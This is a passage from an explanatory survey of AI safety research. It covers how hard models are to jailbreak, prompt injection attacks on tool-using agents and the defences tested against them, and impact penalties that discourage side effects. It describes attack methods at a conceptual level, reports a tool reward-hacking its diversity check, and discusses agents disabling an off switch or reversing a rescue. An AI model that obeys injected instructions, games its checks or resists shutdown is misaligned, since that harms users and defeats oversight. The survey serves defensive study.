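Fewer than 2% of the stopped conversations are dangerous if there are 100 serious attempts, and about 16% are if there are 1,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.38%, the filter would stop about 38,000 harmless conversations.

An error rate of 0.05% seems tolerable if a false alarm only cuts off an answer. It would be far too high for banning or reporting people after one alarm, because about 98% of them would be innocent. Repeated alarms from one account are better evidence, but harmless users can also set off the filter repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists would probably trigger most of the 5,000 false alarms.

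### From ten minutes to seven hours

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests described so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers government tests of more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

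The effort required has risen, however. The Institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, head of the Institute's red team (its simulated attackers), called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and two systems are too few to establish a trend.

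Protection also varies widely by type of request and by model. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Users can download open-weight models, cheaply remove the refusal training, and switch off any filters.

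The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that more capable models resist jailbreaks better, though many people had expected them to because they would understand what the user was trying to do. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The effort a company put into its safeguards mattered much more. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot. Probes should help with this because they use the guarded model's own activations.

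In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute's red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

### Measuring the attacker's compute

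Hours of expert time are hard to compare between teams, and a success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't account for how much compute each attempt takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations for every model an attack uses and plot the share of successful attacks against the total. They then use the curve to find the compute at which half of the attacks succeed.

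The experiments used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. One attack uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, and another applies ready-made templates to the request.

| Weights | Gradient search: trillions of operations for 50% success | Gradient search: success within ten steps | Templates: trillions of operations for 50% success | Templates: success within ten steps |
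|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The largest model takes 20 times as much compute to break by gradient search as the smallest, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. An attacker would choose the templates, so the extra size gives little protection. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model, since the largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest and the compute for each step of the search is roughly proportional to the number of weights. The drop in attack success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance.

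Safety training had mixed effects. A version of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 with extra safety training resisted templates slightly better than the original. It did much worse against gradient search, which succeeded 67% of the time within ten steps, compared with 36% for the original. The effort needed to break that version also differed about fivefold between kinds of harm. These results cover models of up to 8 billion weights and attacks of up to ten steps. None of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence, so the effort actually needed is probably lower.

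Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied size more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which makes the results relevant to jailbreak filters. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. In one model family, the attack success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

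They then gave the models adversarial training and measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. For every model size, the compute needed for an attack grew more slowly than the compute used for defence, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. If attack compute grew as the square root of defence compute, for example, a defender who used four times as much would only double what the attacker needed. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run if this continues, but they are extrapolating from fairly small models. Their attacker also had to use more compute for every new text, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it.

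*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of attacking leading commercial models. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. All four models have the same kinds of users, so an attacker can pick a cheaper target.

### A cost or a property

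Researchers disagree about whether attack times like these measure robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow their view from cryptography, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. A defense is good enough if attacks take more effort than they are worth. By this standard, raising the time needed to break a system from ten minutes to seven hours is progress.

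The UK AI Security Institute argues that such delays are useful because they give governments and others time to prepare. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to figures the institute cites, and nobody can keep safeguards on them. Strong filters on the leading models therefore keep a dangerous capability out of easy reach until open-weight models catch up.

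Rando and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, and a rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable. They also worry that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to return to smaller problems with measurable answers, such as studying one kind of harm at a time on models that anyone can download. On this view, a system either is or isn't robust under a stated threat model, and measuring how hard it is to break is a poor substitute for establishing whether it is robust.

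The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because others can reuse a published jailbreak with almost no effort until the company fixes the flaw, whereas breaking one encrypted message usually doesn't help with the next, which has a different key. Also, like robust accuracy, the measured effort needed to find a jailbreak is only an upper bound on the true value.

How much a price matters also depends on the attacker. A spammer who has to make a profit will not pay $14,000 for a jailbreak, but a state or a well-funded group planning a chemical attack could easily afford it. The sceptics have the stronger case for that kind of harm, because what matters is whether a determined attacker can succeed at all. But their proposal offers no quick way to find out. They recommend working on small, measurable problems, and adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 is such a problem that is still unsolved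 after a decade.

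## Prompt injection: agents that obey instructions hidden in what they read

In a prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions somewhere a language model will read them, such as an email, a web page or a file of code. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never talk to the model. The danger comes from agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or making payments.

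### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email about a team lunch, and the email ends with an instruction for any AI reading it to add a compliment about the sender. The agent should leave the compliment out because the user didn't ask for it, but an agent vulnerable to prompt injection adds it.

The cause is the way a language model receives its input. The software around the model joins the developer's rules r, the user's request u and the email e into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

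P(next token | r, u, e)

A language model receives the user's instructions and the text of an email in a single sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's words more authority than the email's, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. Programmers can prevent a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that data can never act as a command, but a standard language model has no equivalent way to separate them.

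An agent can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. Someone may ask it to install a program by following the steps in a guide, or to do whatever their landlord asks in an email. The same sentence can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another. The injected action is also often harmless in itself. Forwarding an invoice is ordinary office work, so a jailbreak filter that looks for dangerous content would have no basis for blocking it.

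### AgentDojo

Researchers often measure prompt injection with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's instructions in the output of one of the agent's tools. *Only What You've Signed up For*, a 2026 paper on secure agents, gives the example of an agent answering Slack messages, one of which is meant to make it send the attacker money.

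Prompt injection tests measure three rates: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran 949 such tests in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. With no defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 83.02% of tasks without an attack and 50.01% under attack, and 57.69% of attacks succeeded.

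### More attacks, weaker training

A common way to harden an agent is to run an automated attack tool against it, keep every injection that works, and retrain the agent on the collection. A November 2026 study of a system called PIPETTE, by a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden, gives reason to doubt that a larger collection protects the agent better. Zorz (2026) describes their experiments in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

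They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

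The researchers think a lack of variety in the attacks explains at least part of the gap. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Consistent with this, PISmith collected about 19 working attacks for every task it broke, and RL-Hammer about 23. Both tools include a check meant to force variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool had satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, a small case of reward hacking. A model retrained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks may learn to resist those very well but remain vulnerable to others. Similarly, training KataGo on one version of the ring attack didn't protect it from the next.

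*AutoPI* (2026), another November paper, found more direct evidence that existing tools keep producing the same kinds of attack. It sorted successful attacks on a larger Qwen model into 34 techniques. Three existing tools together covered 28 of them, and the best single tool covered 22. *AutoPI*'s attacker, which aims for variety, covered 31. These counts don't show that training on more varied attacks produces a safer agent.

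PIPETTE tries to do that in two steps. It first groups successful attacks by the trick they use and gives the attack tool a bonus for any working attack whose trick is new to it. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. The second step addresses a side effect of ordinary hardening, which can teach an agent to quit whenever something looks suspicious, stopping the attack but leaving the user's task unfinished.

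On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained this way. With no attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks and the original completed 61.86%. The difference is about three tasks, too few to call an improvement, but the training doesn't seem to have made the agent too cautious to do its work. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded more often, on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks for the three models tested this way.

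The comparison between the two attack tools uses only 40 tasks. If both collections of attacks were equally good for training, a gap as large as 19 failures against 11 would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the failure rates of 47.5% and 27.5% are a poor guide to ordinary use. PISmith and RL-Hammer also differ in more than the variety of their attacks. The result is good evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of training data, but weaker evidence that a lack of variety explains the difference.

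### Why fixed tests mislead

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with success rates above 90%. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Their designers had tested them against fixed or weak attacks, as did the designers of many early defences for image classifiers. Tests in both fields need an attacker who knows the defence and can try again after failing.

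In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on defences for agents that use websites. They built 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. The attacker knew each defence's rules and inputs but not its weights, and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as typing something into a fake sign-in page, and not if it only clicked a link. Success averaged 91.87% over ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% over eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Some of the successful pages also worked on other agents without changes.

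Defences are even harder to compare because researchers test them on different tasks and with different attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common platform for testing them, and notes that many defences that first seemed effective did poorly on more varied data.

### Training the model

The three kinds of defence change the model, what it reads, or what it can do. OpenAI's main defence changes the model. While training its attacker, *GPT-Red*, the company rewarded it for successful injections and rewarded the defending models for resisting them and completing their original task, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

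The resulting attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public attack contest, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

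OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports no loss of ordinary ability, which makes this approach attractive. However, the model still receives everything as one stream of text, and nobody can prove that it will resist an attack that GPT-Red never found.

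### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter examines outside text before the agent sees it. The simplest kind is a detector that discards anything suspicious. This can stop the user's task too, because the discarded email may also contain the information the user needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead tested a "sanitizer", a second language model that removes suspicious instructions and passes on the rest. They compared it with other defences for GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

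| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Special characters around outside text | 71.66% | 55.64% | 41.65% |
| Detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 53.60% | 54.50% | 0.00% |

Marking outside text with special characters helped only a little, as one would expect if markers are just more tokens for the model to interpret. The sanitizer looks best in the table, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that their simple sanitizer did so well partly because the benchmarks' attacks are weak. They built a stronger, adaptive attack to replace them.

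They also found faulty scoring in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The attack success rate against the sanitizer was 16.33%, partly because the benchmark counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

The sanitizer is also a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows about it can try to write instructions that it will miss or that will fool both it and the agent.

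### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Defenses in the third family are built on the assumption that some injections will fool the model, so they limit what those injections can then do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It splits the work between a language model that plans without ever reading outside text and a second one that reads outside text but has no tools.

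Suppose a user asks CaMeL to summarize Dana's latest email and send the summary to Lee. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's latest email, has the reading model summarize it, and sends the summary to Lee. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from Dana.

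The reading model then writes the summary, and the interpreter records that the summary also derives from Dana's email. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks these records against written policies about what may go to whom. If the policies allow Lee to see material from Dana, it sends the summary.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The reading model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything. The planning model wrote the program before the reading model opened the email, and the program has no step that accesses the files. If a different task took the recipient's address from the email, the interpreter would have a record of where the address came from, and a policy could make the interpreter stop or ask the user.

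CaMeL doesn't protect the content of the summary, though. The reading model could still write something false, and the compliment in the lunch email could still reach the user.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when there is no attack. With GPT-4o, it completed 53.60% of AgentDojo tasks, against 83.02% for the undefended agent. The gap of 29 points is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's published results and used the published figure instead. One reason for such losses is that some tasks require the agent to read before it can plan. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's email, a planner that can't see the email can't write the steps. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, 54.50% against 50.01%.

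Someone also has to write the policies. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a related design, CoDA, that kept the attack success rate at 0% in every AgentDojo suite, however many tries an adaptive attacker had. But CoDA had an ideal policy for every task in the test, so the result shows that software can enforce a correct policy against a determined attacker, but leaves open who will write correct policies for the many different tasks people give agents.

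The sanitizer's zero is a measurement, like robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a better attack could raise it. CaMeL's zero, by contrast, follows largely from its design, which makes it more like a certified radius. It holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are right. But this guarantee covers only actions, and CaMeL makes the agent much worse at ordinary tasks.

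Companies already sell cruder versions of the same idea. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits or turns off features that an attacker could use to extract data. These limits apply whether or not the model notices an attack. Requiring a person to approve every payment or deletion works similarly, provided the person reads each request before approving it.

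### Current rates

OpenAI's 2026 documents give the share of GPT-Red's attacks that each model resists, which the table converts to attack success rates. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions are in outside material that the model reads, as in this section's examples.

| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
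|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

The figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, which summarizes OpenAI's October card. Astra's indirect rate is about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a very large improvement in two months. But in October ChatGPT's paying users got GPT-6 Sol, whose rate is 14 times Astra's, and its free users got Luna, whose rate is 20 times Astra's. Luna may have become slightly worse, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 2.94% for the GPT-5.6 version.

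These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can send many emails. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes this point about GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, 95% at GPT-6 Sol's and 19% at Astra's. These figures are probably too high because they assume that attempts are independent, and real ones aren't. If a model always failed in a few scenarios and never in the others, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating an attack. Even so, a 3% rate is not close to safe for an agent that reads strangers' messages all day.

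Failure rates from different tests aren't directly comparable, even for similar models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in an older OpenAI test that used known injections in connected apps. The July version failed 3.77% of the time against GPT-Red. OpenAI has since retired the older test because it is too easy for recent models.

Tests also define a successful attack differently. OpenAI averages over single attempts, whereas PIPETTE's 10% is the share of deliberately hard tasks on which an attacker succeeded when given about 250 tries. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent finishes the attacker's task, while other tests of web agents require just one click.

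Two models' scores on the same test may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan replays 85 recorded agent runs on a new model and inserts an injection partway through. The report warns that a model may behave oddly when it continues another model's run. Gray Swan also trained the attacker against Claude models, so it may be worse at finding other models' weaknesses and make them look safer than they are.

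*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Fernando Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment, run outside the laboratories, in which anyone could email an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If those emails had been independent and typical of real attacks, the success rate would very likely be below 0.05%.

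But the assistant had been instructed not to reply to emails, which made a leak harder. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that they were probably a security exercise, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more suspicious of later ones, until Irarrázaval changed the setup. A real attacker would more likely send one careful message among hundreds of ordinary ones.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, took the result as a sign that the labs' training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

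## SafeLife and small grid worlds: penalizing side effects

The remaining cases have no attacker. In this one, the harm comes from a reward that leaves something out, like the vase in the path of the box-carrying robot. Researchers have tried to fix such rewards by adding a general penalty for changing the world. They have tested this mostly in grid worlds (simulated rooms a few squares across) and in SafeLife, a much larger and less predictable game.

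### Why nobody can list the harms

Penalizing a robot for breaking a vase protects only the vase, and a designer can't foresee everything else the robot might damage. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in which a full description of an action has to cover everything the action leaves unchanged.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a lower bound on how much information a written reward must contain about what people want. Identifying one safe outcome can take a very large amount of information, and one is not enough, because the agent may be unable to achieve it. If each safe outcome is attainable with probability p, an agent working down a list of them would go through 1/p on average, or 100 outcomes at p = 1%.

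An impact penalty charges the agent for change itself. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This formula comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, who prefer a penalty to a flat ban on irreversible acts. A cook cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the vase.

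### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But then every irreversible act costs the same, and an agent that has to break one egg may as well set fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state x in the set of possible states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

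In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The measure is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

Take a world with two positions, left and right, and one vase.

| State | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | Yes | No |
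| Right, vase intact | Yes | No |
| Left, vase broken | Yes | Yes |
| Right, vase broken | Yes | Yes |

Breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so d is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5β. Walking from left to right incurs no penalty because the agent can walk back. Adding more positions doesn't change the penalty for breaking the vase, because the vase is still intact in half of the states.

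The figure therefore also applies to the box-carrying robot. Its straight route was worth 0.66 and its detour 0.53, and the vase fell on the third step. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.5β for breaking the vase lowers the straight route's value at the start by 0.9² × 0.5β, or 0.405β. The detour becomes the better route once this reduction exceeds the gap of 0.125, which happens when β is above about 0.31. If the penalty applies again on each step until the box arrives, the threshold falls to about 0.114.

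The penalty grows more slowly than the damage. In a room full of vases, breaking the first makes half of the states unreachable, the second another quarter and the third another eighth. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and after the first few, each additional vase adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might correct this, but people would have to supply the weights.

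### Abilities and future tasks

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, measures what the agent is able to achieve instead of counting states. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns a Q function for each. The penalty for action a is

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

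where ∅ means doing nothing and λ plays the part of β. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and the agent could expect 10 from the first and 5 from the second if it waited. Breaking the vase would change these to 0 and 5.5. The total change is 10.5, and dividing by 15 gives a penalty of 0.7λ.

The penalty includes the gain of 0.5 as well as the loss. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues reason that most goals depend on the same things, such as working equipment, so preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

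The third measure is a bonus for staying able to do other jobs. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent expects an unknown second task in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase. When it finishes the current task it receives

β · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

and at each earlier step it receives 1 − γ times as much. F(i) is the probability of future task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and n′ᵢ is the number from the baseline state. If a task takes three steps from the actual state and five from the baseline, the formula uses five, so the agent gains nothing by making later tasks easier than they would have been. An impossible task takes infinitely many steps and adds nothing. In a world without randomness, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability if both use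 the same baseline.

### The choice of baseline

All three measures need a baseline state, and each obvious choice has a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues use conveyor belt examples to show two of these flaws.

The first belt carries a plate of sushi towards a customer, while the agent has an unrelated task. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized when the customer eats the sushi, because states that contain the sushi can no longer be reached. The agent is penalized even if it did nothing, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. This incentive disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, because the customer eats the sushi in that baseline too.

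The second belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The baseline is the world where the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. To avoid this penalty, the agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

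Turner and colleagues solve this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives the penalty for the rescue once, when it collects the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. When an agent places a vase on a moving belt, the immediate effect is only a change in the vase's position. By the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline doesn't penalize it. The usual fix is to simulate and compare two futures at each step, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle in both from then on.

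Even that fails in an example from the future-task paper. An agent going to the shop has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline in which the agent never left the house would give it a reason to close the door, so Krakovna and colleagues went back in 2020 to a baseline that runs from the start, which also brings back offsetting.

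### Results in grid worlds

In earlier experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents with every combination of measure and baseline. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the customer's sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, agents trained with either measure avoided these mistakes and also passed a third test, in which the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. Agents penalized only for losing the ability to return to the baseline failed the box test every time, because any push was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

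These results are best-case because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β for each penalty and each world that scored highest on a hidden measure that included the side effects. A designer with such a measure would have little need for the penalty.

Turner and colleagues used five small grid worlds, each designed to test for one mistake: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

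| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
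| AUP, stepwise, no simulated futures | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The version without simulated futures fails the off-switch test because an agent that waits can still disable the switch one step later. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now increases the expected discounted total of that reward by only 1 compared with disabling it one step later, but by 250 compared with being shut off.

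Only the full version of AUP passes all five tests. However, Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass them all if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the table is better evidence for those two changes than for AUP as a measure.

The future-task experiments included harder puzzles, in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. An agent with a bonus for keeping its starting state reachable left as many boxes trapped as an agent with no bonus, because collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable. The exact future-task method caused no side effects and did not interfere with the sushi, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle and reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04, but it hit the vase in about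 an eighth of its runs in a much easier world.

Memory is a serious obstacle for the exact methods. Relative reachability stores a value for every pair of states. A room with 100 positions and 20 breakable objects has about 100 million states, and therefore about 10¹⁶ pairs.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a larger test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. An empty cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread, and removing one cell can later destroy a whole pattern.

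The agent moves through the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a marked area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The program runs the world with and without the agent, averages 1,000 successive states of each run, and calculates how far the green cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. The agent never receives this score, because it could then learn to spare only green cells.

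Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels where nothing moved by itself, this reduced side effects somewhat, but the agent also completed less of the task. On one set of building levels, raising the penalty lowered the average side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.13 and the share of the task completed from 48% to 27%.

Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. On these levels, the penalty made agents interfere, as in the sushi restaurant example. When the task was to remove red cells, an agent without a penalty barely affected the yellow patterns, with a disturbance score of 0.09. A mild penalty raised the score to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new yellow cells to restore the original scene. The agent with the penalty also took 988 steps per level instead of 131.

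AUP did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) trained it in three stages. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random and collected pictures of the game. These were used to train an autoencoder, a network that compressed each picture into a single number and then tried to rebuild the picture from it. That number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could earn. In the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the real task with the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. If λ is too large too early, the agent learns to do nothing.

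The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes an agent with a starting-state penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
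| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP's advantage over the simpler penalty is clearest near spawners, where the world changes without the agent. In the three still worlds, the agent causes almost every change, so a crude penalty on change works fairly well as a safety measure.

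The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs on the easy building task with other sets of levels, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent, rather than the 28% in the main comparison. The agents in the main comparison also trained on only eight levels at a time and were tested on the same eight. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. The penalty also shapes only the finished policy, so an agent can do a lot of damage while it learns. Explicit cost limits, covered in the next section, address this problem more directly.

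### What one random reward showed

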